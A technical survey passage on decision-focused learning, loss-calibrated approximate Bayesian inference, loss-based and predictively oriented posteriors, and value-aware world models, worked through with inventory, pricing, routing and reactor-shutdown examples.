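$$\frac{da^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial a^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial a\,\partial\theta}.$$

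For the shop, this formula shows that the order rises by 2.3 units for each unit increase in the standard deviation. Constraints add equations but don't change the method. In a linear problem, the second derivative with respect to *a* is zero and the formula breaks down, so practitioners add a small quadratic term to the objective. The optimizer then splits travellers between the roads in proportions that change smoothly with the predicted costs, as long as those costs are close to each other. A larger quadratic term provides a gradient over a wider range of predictions, but it also trains the model on smoothed decisions that nobody will make in practice.

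Newer surrogates try to stay closer to the real loss. The perturbation-gradient loss of Huang and Gupta, one of several that Liu lists, uses the fact that a plan's real cost is itself a derivative. Let z(ĉ) be the cost of the best plan under the predictions. If one adds a small multiple h of the true costs to the predictions, z changes by about h times the real cost of the plan. The surrogate is therefore

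$$\frac{z(\hat c)-z(\hat c-hc)}{h},$$

which is continuous and approaches the real cost as h shrinks. In the example with skewed costs, h = 0.1 is small enough for it to choose the fixed road. It is not convex, though, so training can end at a poor local minimum. Bennouna, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Optimization Under Model Misspecification*, designed a surrogate specifically for misspecified families, with guarantees that it is tractable and that minimizing it leads to good decisions. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) keeps the original decision loss and combines its gradient with that of the prediction loss, which still gives a direction where the decision loss is flat. This led to lower decision loss than the alternatives on three tasks.

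### What the training costs

Most of these methods have to solve an optimization problem for every training example, again and again. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, compare the work per example in each epoch:

| Method | Work per example and epoch |
|---|---|
| Fitting for prediction | One pass through the model |
| SPO+ | One pass and one solve |
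| Differentiating through the optimizer | One pass, one solve and one differentiation of the solution |
| Learned loss | One pass, after many solves before training |
| Dual-guided loss | One pass, and one solve every U epochs |

A learned loss is a simple function that researchers fit to the regret of many trial predictions, so that training no longer needs the solver. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues propose the dual-guided loss for problems in which each person or item gets one of several options and the options compete for limited capacity, such as matching refugees to towns. If each town's places have a price, every refugee can be assigned to the town with the highest predicted benefit minus price, without solving the whole problem at once. The solver computes these prices, known as dual variables, and training reuses them for many epochs. A softmax replaces the choice of the best town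 with weights that change smoothly.

They tested the dual-guided loss on matching 10 or 50 people to 3 locations and on choosing among 24 or 48 time slots using Irish electricity prices. The prediction models were linear or logistic, so in the matching task they couldn't represent the interactions in the true benefits. In all four settings, the dual-guided loss reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ or differentiation. On the larger problem of each kind, differentiation eventually achieved slightly lower regret but took roughly a hundred times as long. The comparison left out learned losses and versions of SPO+ that reuse earlier solutions, so it doesn't show that the dual-guided loss is the fastest method.

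### Which fit has the lower regret

Suppose the model is misspecified, and let θ\* be the parameter in the family whose decisions have the lowest true expected cost. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that as the data grow, the decision-focused fit approaches θ\*, while maximum likelihood approaches the KL-closest model. The limiting regret of the decision-focused fit is therefore never larger than that of maximum likelihood.

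Their more surprising theorem shows that the order reverses when the family is correct. Both regrets then go to zero in proportion to 1/n, so the comparison depends on the distribution of n times the regret. Maximum likelihood is no more likely than the decision-focused fit to exceed any given threshold for this quantity, because regret near the optimum is roughly a quadratic function of the parameter error, and by the Cramér–Rao bound no regular estimator has a smaller error in large samples than maximum likelihood. Both theorems also hold when the decision depends on features. For linear costs the gap can be wider, since Hu, Kallus and Mao had found that fitting for prediction can converge much faster when the family is correct.

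Elmachtoub and colleagues include a third method, sample average approximation, which uses no model and picks the action that would have had the lowest cost on the records. It ranks last of the three if the model family is correct and first if the family is misspecified, where its regret still goes to zero. A wrong model can still be worth fitting when decisions depend on features. In that setting, sample average approximation can match each recorded situation with the ideal action for the one outcome that followed, but this gives no guidance for a new situation.

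The shop has no features, so the methods are easy to compare there. The table gives the expected regret for a shortage cost of 99.

| Family | Fitted by | After 99 days | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (misspecified) | Maximum likelihood | At least 131 | 131 |
| Normal (misspecified) | Decision cost | 57 | 0 |
| Exponential (correct) | Maximum likelihood | 11 | 0 |
| Exponential (correct) | Decision cost | 57 | 0 |

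The decision-focused fit has the same regret in both families because either family can produce any order. After 99 days, its order equals the highest demand on record, as it would under sample average approximation. Maximum likelihood uses all 99 days to estimate the mean, which helps only if the exponential shape is right. If it is, the decision-focused fit needs about 4.7 times as many days as maximum likelihood to reach the same regret in large samples. With a shortage cost of 9, this factor is 1.7 because the order then depends on less extreme days.

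Decision-focused fitting can only choose among the models in its family. In one of Elmachtoub and colleagues' experiments, a shop sells five products with a shortage cost of 5 and a surplus cost of 1. Demand for each product has a standard deviation of 1, but the model assumes values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and its single free parameter scales all the means together. With unlimited data, this set-up implies a regret of about 7.6 for maximum likelihood and 6.8 for the decision-focused fit, when the best possible cost is 7.5. The decision-focused fit still has high regret because it can adjust only the means, not the incorrect standard deviations. In simulations with 10 to 50 observations, the three methods already ranked as the theorems predict for large samples. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed standard deviations from correct to wrong, the order gradually reversed.

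### How wrong the family has to be

With limited data, the better fit depends on how wrong the model family is, although the limiting theorems favour the decision-focused fit under any misspecification that affects the decision, however small. When the family is clearly wrong, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* finds that the regret of the decision-focused fit approaches a lower limit, and does so in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n typical of maximum likelihood. As the sample grows, the probability of exceeding a regret level between the two limits approaches one for maximum likelihood and zero for the decision-focused fit. When the family is nearly right, the limits almost coincide, so maximum likelihood can do better.

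*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* works out where the balance changes. Suppose the true distribution differs from the family by an amount t, in a direction that affects the decision. Sampling error is of the order 1/√n, and the result depends on which of the two is larger:

| Misspecification | Lowest regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than sampling error | Maximum likelihood | Sample average approximation |
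| About equal | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger than sampling error | Sample average approximation | Maximum likelihood |

The decision-focused fit ranks in the middle in the first and last rows of the table. When the two errors are about equal, its bias and variance are also in the middle, and this compromise can give it the lowest regret. It had the lowest regret in that regime in the paper's simulations of a stock-ordering problem, and the results in the other two regimes matched the table.

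The same family can therefore move from the first row to the last as the data accumulate. A deviation of size t is negligible while n is far below 1/t² and dominates once n is far above it. This is only a rough scale, because the constants depend on the loss and nobody knows t in advance.

An analyst can fit the model both ways and compare the cost of the decisions on held-out data. The comparison takes many observations if the expensive outcomes are rare. The shop loses an average of 131 per day by ordering 333 instead of 461, but the daily difference in cost has a standard deviation of about 1,600. The shop would need around 600 held-out days for the average difference to reach two standard errors.

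Maximum likelihood is the better default when data are scarce and the model family has passed checks in the region that matters for the decision, such as the upper tail of demand. It is also the choice that requires less computation when the loss is linear and a flexible model can capture the mean. The decision-focused fit is better when the family is visibly wrong, the loss is known and stable, and data are plentiful. If the problem has no features or complicated constraints, sample average approximation is worth trying before either.

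### A model tuned to one loss

If the supplier changes its terms and the shortage cost falls from 99 to 9, the best order becomes 230. The KL-closest normal gives an order of 228, which costs only 0.01% more than the best order. The model with a standard deviation of 155, which gave the best order under the old loss, now gives an order of 299, which costs 8% more. The KL-closest model does well here largely by luck, because the normal and exponential distributions have similar 90% levels. The refitted model does worse because it was adjusted only at the 99% level.

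The loss does not even determine a unique model. Many normals have their 99% level at 461, including one with a mean of 129 and a standard deviation of 143. That one fits demand somewhat better than the normal with a standard deviation of 155, yet it costs 11% more than necessary under the new terms. Linear problems have a similar ambiguity. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) points out that multiplying all predicted costs by a positive number leaves the decision loss unchanged. A model trained only on this loss can therefore rank routes well while predicting costs on a meaningless scale. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues add a squared prediction error to their loss, partly to stabilize training, and such a term also ties the predictions to real quantities. Loss-calibrated inference, which adapts an approximate posterior to a loss, likewise depends on the chosen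 loss.

A forecaster whose users have different losses needs another approach. Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed one in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which they call decision calibration. It requires the model to predict correctly, on average, what each user's decision rule will cost. The guarantee follows in one line. Let a be the rule that is best under the model for some loss, and b another rule for which the model's predicted cost is also correct. Then

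$$\text{true cost of }a=\text{predicted cost of }a\le\text{predicted cost of }b=\text{true cost of }b.$$

The model can be wrong in every other respect, as long as it predicts these costs correctly. The method searches for a loss and a decision rule for which predicted and actual costs differ, corrects the predictions in the situations that produce the gap, and repeats. If users choose among a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs only polynomially many examples, whereas matching the full distribution of outcomes at every prediction would take a number that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

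The shop could have used this idea as a warning. With a shortage cost of 99, the KL-closest normal predicts that its order of 333 will cost 267 per day, but the true cost is 592. But a gap between the predicted and true costs does not always mean the decision is bad. With a shortage cost of 9, the same model predicts a cost of 175 when the true cost is 230, yet its order is almost optimal.

*Omnipredictors* (2021), by Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, gives a related guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes. An omnipredictor is a single set of predicted probabilities that any user can convert into actions for their own loss. For every loss in a large class, those actions must do almost as well as the best rule for that loss in a comparison class. The paper shows that multicalibration is enough to guarantee this for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. Multicalibration roughly means that,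 among cases with the same predicted probability, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every rule in the comparison class.

Both methods avoid the trade-off within a misspecified family because their corrections can produce predictions that no model in the family could make. They need more data and computation than a single fit. An omnipredictor's guarantee is only relative to its comparison class, so it is weak if every rule in that class is poor. Both methods' guarantees hold only on average over the data distribution.

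### Robust versions

A decision-focused model may also perform badly when conditions change after training. *3D-Learning* (2026) reports that its performance drops significantly outside the training distribution. The usual response is to train against the worst distribution within some distance ε of the training distribution P₀:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(a_\theta,y)\big],$$

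where a_θ is the action that the model with parameter θ recommends. If D is the KL divergence of P₀ from P, with P as the true distribution, a radius of 0.018 is enough to include a rise in the shop's mean demand from 100 to 120. An order of 461 would then cost 8% more than the best order for the new demand. A larger radius protects against bigger changes but leads to higher costs if nothing changes.

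*Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization* (Yamao, Kobayashi et al., 2026) treats two problems separately. For errors in the recorded costs, it minimizes the worst regret over a set of cost vectors around each record. For changes after training, it uses a set of distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In experiments, both training losses reduced regret and gave more stable decisions than earlier robust methods. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) instead protects against rare large losses under the training distribution. It minimizes the average regret over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, rather than over all cases as ordinary methods do. The trained model still gives a single prediction per cost, so using it takes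 no more computation than using an ordinary model.

The choice of distance determines which changes a robust method can protect against. Every distribution within a finite KL radius, measured as above, gives zero probability to whatever has zero probability under P₀. These distributions can give more weight to rare days on record, but none to anything that never happened. A Wasserstein set can include demand higher than any on record. This helps only because the shop knows its loss for every combination of order and demand, so it can work out what an order would cost at that higher demand.

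### Costs that the records do not contain

The score step assumes that the decision maker can work out what an action would have cost, even if nobody took it. The shop can do this for any order as long as it records demand. If it records only sales, on days it sold out it knows that demand was at least as high as its stock, but not how many more customers a larger order would have served.

The monopolist who had only charged prices between 4 and 6 is worse off. According to the fitted line, the best price is 10, but that choice can't be scored because there is no record of the revenue at 10. Taking the revenue from the fitted line would be circular, because the score is supposed to detect the line's error. If the monopolist compared only the prices on record, they would charge 6 and earn 420. They would avoid the disastrous price of 10 but would not learn that they could earn 480 by charging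 8.

The two routes, C and R, are an intermediate case, because a few travellers did take R. If the analyst knows that one trip in 1,000 used R, they can count each of those trips 1,000 times when scoring a policy of always taking R. After 100,000 trips, a decision-focused fit would then choose model B and send everyone along C, although maximum likelihood would still favour model A.

After 1,000 trips, the same method is unreliable. On average, only one of those trips is on R, and the score depends on an arbitrary choice between adding up weighted failures and adding up weighted successes. With failures, R looks perfect whenever it has no recorded failure, which happens 41% of the time. With successes, R looks better than C only when it has at least one recorded success, which happens 10% of the time. Both scores are correct on average over many datasets, but with so few trips on R, either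 can lead the analyst to choose the wrong route.

Most theory about learning decisions from records does not address this problem. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) notes that most of this theory bounds regret under the distribution that produced the training data. The paper's own method looks for policies that do well in the worst case over distributions within a given divergence of that one, but it still requires records of the actions it compares. Value-aware training of world models has the same limit, because it changes which prediction errors count but not which situations the records include.

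## Adapting approximate Bayesian inference to the loss

Loss-calibrated inference keeps the model but changes how the analyst approximates its posterior, whereas decision-focused learning fits a different model. Analysts use it because nobody can compute the exact posterior of most modern models, including neural networks.

### Why only an approximation depends on the loss

Let θ stand for the unknown quantities, p(θ) for their posterior, and U(θ, h) for the utility of action h when θ is true. A Bayesian picks the action with the highest expected utility,

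$$G(h)=\int p(\theta)\,U(\theta,h)\,d\theta.$$

The exact posterior gives the right value of G for every utility function, so it need not depend on the utility. If the utility changes, the Bayesian repeats only this last step.

An approximation q to the posterior p has to leave something out, and what it can safely omit depends on the decision. Variational inference, a common method, picks the distribution with the smallest KL(q‖p) from a family of simple distributions. The order of q and p is the reverse of that used for fitting models to data, so the divergence averages over values that are likely under q. Omitting a region with little posterior probability adds little to this divergence, even if that region is important for the decision.

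Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, illustrate this with a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the meltdown threshold. The normal distribution with the smallest KL(q‖p) covers only the large peak. Minimizing KL(p‖q) gives a wider normal that still puts too little probability above the threshold. Both approximations lead the operator to keep the plant running, although shutting it down is the best decision under the exact posterior. A third normal leads to the shutdown even though it describes the posterior poorly.

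They therefore propose judging q by its regret under the exact posterior, which is G at the best action minus G at the action chosen using q. KL(p‖q) is the special case where the action is to report a density for θ and the loss is the negative log of that density at the true value. For other losses, the two measures can disagree even in simple problems. If the task is to predict a curve under squared loss, for example, the regret depends on where future inputs will lie, but the KL divergence does not.

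### A lower bound on expected utility

Minimizing this regret directly would require the exact expected utilities, which are out of reach. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues maximize a lower bound instead. Assume that utilities are positive, and multiply and divide by q inside the integral. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log G(h)=\log\int q\,\frac{p\,U}{q}\,d\theta\;\ge\;\int q\log\frac{p\,U}{q}\,d\theta=\mathbb{E}_q[\log U(\theta,h)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

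The first term is the average log utility of the action under the approximation, and the second penalizes distance from the posterior. To maximize the bound, the analyst needs to know the posterior only up to a constant factor, which the product of prior and likelihood provides.

The gap between the two sides is also a KL divergence, from q to the reweighted posterior p_h = pU/G(h), which gives more weight to values of θ where action h does well. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

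1. Keep the action fixed and choose the q in the family that is closest to p_h.
2. Keep q fixed and choose the action with the highest average log utility under q.

Neither step can lower the bound. In the 2011 experiments, the alternation usually settled in fewer than five rounds.

An analyst can convert a loss L into a utility U = M − L, where M exceeds the largest possible loss. The choice of M doesn't change which action is best under the exact posterior, but it does change the approximation q. As M grows, the ratios between utilities approach 1, so the reweighting has less effect and the method approaches ordinary variational inference.

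### A danger that the approximation leaves out

Suppose the posterior gives 95% to "safe" and 5% to "dangerous". Continuing has a utility of 100 if safe and 0 if dangerous, while stopping has a utility of 99 either way. The expected utilities are 95 and 99, so stopping is the better action. An approximation that puts all its probability on "safe" is only 0.05 nats from the posterior, but continuing then has an expected utility of 100, so maximizing expected utility under the approximation leads to the wrong action.

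Loss calibration does not help if the family contains only this approximation. The bound is log 100 − 0.051 = 4.554 for continuing and log 99 − 0.051 = 4.544 for stopping. For continuing it is exact, since log 95 is also 4.554. Reweighting by the utility of continuing removes the dangerous state, and what remains is exactly the safe-only approximation. For stopping, the bound falls short of the true value, log 99 = 4.595, by the full 0.051. The inequality is loose only for the correct action, and a richer family can close that gap:

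| Probability of danger that the family allows | Ordinary variational inference | Bound for continuing | Bound for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0% | Continues | 4.554 | 4.544 |
| 0% to 0.5% | Continues | 4.554 | 4.561 |
| Any | Stops | 4.554 | 4.595 |

Calibration changes the decision in the middle row. Ordinary variational inference gives danger a probability of 0.5%, which puts the value of continuing at 99.5, so the decision is to continue. The bound, however, is already higher for stopping. In the last row, the family contains the exact posterior, so calibration is unnecessary.

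The alternation can even do harm there. If it starts from continuing, the first step removes the dangerous state, the second step selects continuing again, and the algorithm stays at 4.554 and never reaches 4.595. With only two actions, the analyst can start once from each and compare the bounds, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

A family may also contain an approximation that leads to the right action but does not maximize the bound. Suppose the family has two members, one that puts all its probability on safety and one that puts all its probability on danger. The second leads to stopping, which is the right action, so its regret is zero. But it is 3.0 nats from the posterior, and its bound is only 1.6.

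### What calibration gained in experiments

The first tests used small simulated classification problems in which one kind of error carried a larger loss than the other. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues measured excess risk on a scale from 0, for the exact posterior's decisions, to 1, for always doing the opposite. When the loss for a false positive was 0.19 times that for a false negative, calibration lowered the excess risk of a standard approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When the ratio was 0.05, the excess risk fell only from 0.1891 to 0.1890. Expectation propagation, a more accurate method that does not use the loss, had excess risks of 0.0011 and 0.0033 in the same two cases.

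Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, combined loss calibration with expectation propagation. Expectation propagation approximates the posterior factor by factor, with one factor per observation, and they added the utility as one more factor. In their version of the reactor problem, only the new method led to the decision to shut the reactor down. Variational inference, loss-calibrated variational inference and plain expectation propagation all led to the decision to keep it running.

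They also remove the utility factor before comparing actions, which is useful because the reweighted posterior overstates the value of the action it was built for. In the example above, it gives continuing a value of 100 instead of 95.

On simulated data, however, their method changed excess risk little. It lowered the excess risk of expectation propagation from 0.00010 to 0.00006 for a moderately asymmetric utility, but raised it from 0.00137 to 0.00180 for the most asymmetric one. No difference between a calibrated method and its ordinary version was statistically significant. Both variational methods had excess risks between 0.05 and 0.09 on the same problems, so using a better approximation again helped far more than calibration did.

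Neural networks leave more room for improvement because their approximate posteriors are cruder. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and which they use to draw samples from an approximate posterior. Their method adds one term per training example to the usual training loss:

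$$-\log\sum_{c}U(h_i,c)\,P(y_i=c\,|\,x_i,\theta),$$

where h_i is the label currently chosen for example i and c runs over the possible true labels.

One test of adapting inference to the loss used street scenes, where a network labels every pixel and the utility favours finding pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Most of the gain in expected utility came from choosing each label by its expected utility instead of its probability, which raised the standard network from 0.619 to 0.676 with no change to inference. Adapting the inference raised expected utility further, to 0.685. It also increased the overlap between predicted and true areas, as a share of their combined area, from 0.06 to 0.13 for pedestrians and from 0.28 to 0.39 for cars.

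A common alternative is to give important classes more weight in the training loss. Cobb and colleagues point out that this changes the assumed noise in the data as well as the priorities. When they randomized half the training labels in a digit-recognition task, the loss-calibrated network achieved the highest utility, followed by the unweighted network. The weighted network overfitted the wrong labels and achieved the lowest utility. With clean labels, all three did about equally well.

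Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, extended the method to decisions on a continuous scale, such as a forecast of how often someone will play an artist's songs. Many losses on such scales have no maximum, so no M is large enough. They either set M to a high percentile of the losses observed under ordinary variational inference or used the utility e^{−γL}, which is always positive. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1% to 4% on the music data and by 1% on a small model of school test results. On the music data, calibration took about ten times as long as ordinary variational inference.

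They also show that calibration depends on where the utility scale begins. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change any exact decision, but it weakens the reweighting, which is strongest when the lowest utility is zero. If we add 1,000 to every utility in the example above, the reweighted posterior for continuing gives danger a probability of 4.6% instead of zero. With an unrestricted family, the alternation then moves from continuing to stopping, as it should. Stronger calibration isn't always better, and on the music data M worked best at about the 70th percentile.

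### Correcting decisions after inference

Loss-calibrated inference must be rerun whenever the loss changes. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) leaves the posterior approximation unchanged and trains a small neural network to make decisions from 20 quantiles of the predictive distribution. Training minimizes the actual loss on recorded outcomes. On the same music data, the network reduced both absolute error and losses that penalize over- and underestimates differently by 7% to 24%, but it did not improve squared loss. In another test, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, and the network still made nearly optimal decisions in all three.

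Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, correct the predicted probabilities. For each input, they seek probabilities that give the chosen action a high utility but stay close to the original ones. A single network learns these corrections, so a decision takes one pass through it instead of an average over many sampled networks.

In a simulated task with rare positives, the correction lowered the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference and from 0.018 to 0.017 for a sampling method. These differences are much smaller than the variation across the ten datasets. The gains were clearer in image classification where the system could refer hard cases to an expert. The correction had a lower loss there than both the sampling method and its loss-calibrated version, for every referral loss tested.

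The decision network of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues learns from observed outcomes, whereas the correction of Vadera and colleagues uses inputs without labels and so cannot detect that the model's predictions are wrong.

### How much approximation error a decision can tolerate

*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) examines how accurate a posterior approximation must be for a given decision. An approximation is adequate if the action chosen using it has a regret of at most ε under the exact posterior. The failure radius is the smallest change that would make an adequate approximation inadequate, and the repair radius is the smallest change that would make an inadequate one adequate. Both are measured in nats.

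In the example with 5% danger, continuing becomes the better action once the probability of danger falls below 1%. The failure radius, measured from the exact posterior, is 0.025 nats. Any approximation with a smaller KL(q‖p) is guaranteed to lead to stopping, but the safe-only approximation exceeds the radius, at 0.051 nats. An approximation that gives danger a probability of 0.2% would have a repair radius of only 0.008 nats. The safe-only approximation has an infinite repair radius, because any distribution that gives danger a positive probability has infinite KL divergence from it.

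For decisions with many continuous components, Plummer divides the regret from moving the decision in a given direction by the number of nats needed to move it that far. If this ratio is γ_i in direction i, an error of up to ρ nats can cause a regret of up to ργ_i in that direction. The approximation then has to capture only the directions in which ργ_i exceeds the tolerance ε. With ratios of 100, 10 and 0.1, an error of 0.05 nats can cause regrets of up to 5, 0.5 and 0.005, so only the first two directions matter at a tolerance of 0.1. A restricted family can miss a direction that matters or reach it only through a larger change than necessary.

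These results help explain the uneven gains from calibration, which can help only if the family contains a better decision than the one ordinary inference finds. But the calculation uses regrets under the exact posterior, so the theory is more useful for comparing families in models where the posterior is known than for certifying a single approximation in practice.

### Calibrating to a wrong posterior

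All these distances are measured from the exact posterior, but in a misspecified family that posterior typically concentrates on the KL-closest model, whose best action may be poor. For the shop that fitted an exponential distribution to demand between 80 and 120, the exact posterior leads to the order of about 230 units, which has a regret of 112. An approximation with zero regret by the standard of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues would lead to the same order.

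The calibration term also adds no evidence against the model, because it averages utility over outcomes that the model predicts. The recorded outcomes enter only through the likelihood. A model that wrongly predicts good results for an action therefore scores well on this term.

In the 2011 bound, the utility appears once and the likelihood has one factor per observation, so the data eventually outweigh it. The versions for neural networks and continuous utilities add a utility term for every training example, and its influence persists. In a problem without features, their fit approaches the parameter and action that maximize

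$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_\theta(y)]-\frac1M\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_\theta}[L(h,y)],$$

if the utility term is linearized, as Kuśmierczyk and colleagues often do. The first average is over true outcomes and the second is over the model's own predictions.

The calibration term can make a bad decision worse. For the shop with exponential demand, a normal model and a shortage cost of 99, the KL-closest normal had a standard deviation of 100 and led to an order of 333, at a true cost of 592. Under the model, the best order costs 2.67 times the standard deviation, so the calibration term favours a smaller standard deviation. With M at the 90th percentile of observed losses, as in the main experiments on continuous utilities, the standard deviation falls to 78 in the limit. The order then falls to 282 and the true cost rises to about 780. Decision-focused learning raised the standard deviation to 155 because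 it scored each order against recorded demand.

The decision network trained on recorded outcomes can correct a wrong model, but its designers, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, try to prevent this. In one test they fitted a straight line to strongly curved data, and the unrestricted network learned to bypass the line and follow the data. They regard this as a fault because users may want decisions they can explain by the model, so they add a penalty that pulls decisions back to those implied by the model. Someone who cares only about the loss would want a weak penalty here.

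### Posteriors built from the loss

Another way to bring the recorded costs into Bayesian inference is to put them in the place of the likelihood. This gives a loss-based posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior:

$$\pi(\theta\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^nL(a_\theta,y_i)\Big),$$

where π(θ) is the prior, a_θ is the action recommended by parameter θ, and η is a positive number called the learning rate. As the data grow, this posterior concentrates on parameters whose actions have the lowest true expected loss. It therefore has the same target as decision-focused learning, and in the shop with normal models it would lead to the best order, 461.

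In a related approach, Sheth and Khardon (2020, *Pseudo-Bayesian Learning via Direct Loss Minimization*) choose an approximate posterior by a criterion derived directly from the loss of its predictions. This allows guarantees about that loss, which the standard variational objective does not provide.

A posterior built from a loss has a less clear meaning than one built from a likelihood. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes belief posteriors, which describe what someone believes about uncertain outcomes, from decision posteriors, which are randomized decision rules chosen after seeing the data. Unlike a likelihood, a loss does not fix its own scale, so the analyst has to calibrate the scaling factor η.

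In the shop, setting η to 1 would, in large samples, make the posterior for the best order about a hundred times narrower than the order's sampling error. Recording the costs in pence instead of pounds would make it another ten times narrower. A decision maker who needs only the best order can ignore this, but the posterior's spread misrepresents the uncertainty unless η is well chosen.

### Posteriors built for prediction

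When no loss is known in advance, one can still ask for better predictions than the KL-closest model gives. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, do this by changing what the posterior optimizes. Bayesian updating can be written as a search for the distribution Q over parameters that minimizes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n},$$

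where p_θ is the density of the model with parameter θ and Π is the prior. The first term scores each model separately and averages the scores, so with enough data the best Q puts all its weight on the best single model. The predictively oriented posterior averages the predictions first and then scores the result:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}.$$

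With enough data, its predictions approach those of the best mixture of models in the family. It concentrates on a single model if that model is true, but it can stay spread out permanently if none of them is.

Suppose outcomes come in equal proportions from two normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, and every candidate model is a single normal with variance 1. The ordinary posterior concentrates on a mean of 0 and gives a 0.3% chance of an outcome beyond ±3, while the true chance is 16%. The predictively oriented posterior divides its weight between −2 and 2 and gives the correct chance. If such an outcome causes a loss of 100 and a precaution against it causes a loss of 1, taking the precaution minimizes expected loss only under the second posterior.

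These posteriors are harder to compute because no formula gives their density. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) replaces Q with m equally weighted parameter values and samples them jointly using standard methods. For common scoring rules, the approximation adds an error to the predictive score that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. With the logarithmic score, this amounts to fitting a mixture of m models.

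A better prediction does not necessarily improve a given decision. For the shop with demand between 80 and 120, the best mixture of exponentials is the single exponential with a mean of 100, because every other mixture with that mean is even more spread out. The predictively oriented posterior would therefore also lead to an order of 230 units. A loss-based posterior would shift to the exponentials with a mean of about 50, which lead to the best order.

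The analyst can replace the logarithmic score with another scoring rule, but McLatchie and colleagues require one that penalizes every departure from the true distribution. A decision loss usually fails this condition because many forecasts lead to the same action.

Neither kind of posterior would have helped the monopolist who had only charged prices between 4 and 6. A predictively oriented posterior would concentrate on the same straight line, because it fits those sales perfectly, and a loss-based posterior would have no revenue data at a price of 10.

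## Training a world model on the values it must predict

Choosing a price or an order ends with a single payoff, but a robot that turns into a corridor has to act again from wherever it ends up. A planner for such problems scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. The value V(s) of a situation s is the total reward to expect from there on, discounted by γ per step. For an action a with reward r(s, a), the planner computes

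$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')],$$

where P̂ is the world model and s′ the next situation. The model affects this score only through the average of V(s′). If that average is right, other errors in the prediction do no harm at this step.

### A loss for errors in value

Suppose the robot has taken two corridors equally often. The left one has blue walls, and the door at its end is open 80% of the time. The right one has red walls, and its door is open 40% of the time. An open door is worth 1, a closed door is worth 0, and the wall colour doesn't affect the value. The world model is too small to make both the colour and the door depend on the corridor, so it must give one of them the same probability in both corridors.

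The best single probability is 60% for an open door, with an average KL divergence of 0.086 nats, and 50% for blue walls, with an average of 0.69 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore uses the model's capacity to predict the walls. The model then predicts 60% for both doors, which gives the planner no basis for choosing left.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the log-loss "an overkill" for this purpose. Their value-aware loss counts only errors in average value:

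$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[\max_{V\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}V(s')\Big|^2\right].$$

Here d is the data distribution, P the true dynamics and 𝓕 the set of value functions the planner might use. Nobody knows the right value function before planning, so the loss uses the one in 𝓕 that gives the model the largest error. If 𝓕 contains only the value function from the corridor example, the loss is 0.04 for the model that learned the wall colour and zero for the one that learned the doors.

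If values are bounded, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a small KL divergence gives a small value-aware loss, but the loss can be zero even when the divergence is large. In an early test on a small problem with a coarse model, value-aware training gave more accurate values and higher rewards than maximum likelihood, according to the survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023).

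Finding the worst value function is hard when 𝓕 is a set of neural networks. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) avoids this search by using value iteration, a standard planning method that starts with a rough value function and improves it in rounds. Each round uses only the current estimate, so the model is refit each time to predict the average of that one function. As the amount of data grows, the model's error for a fixed value function approaches that of the best model in the family.

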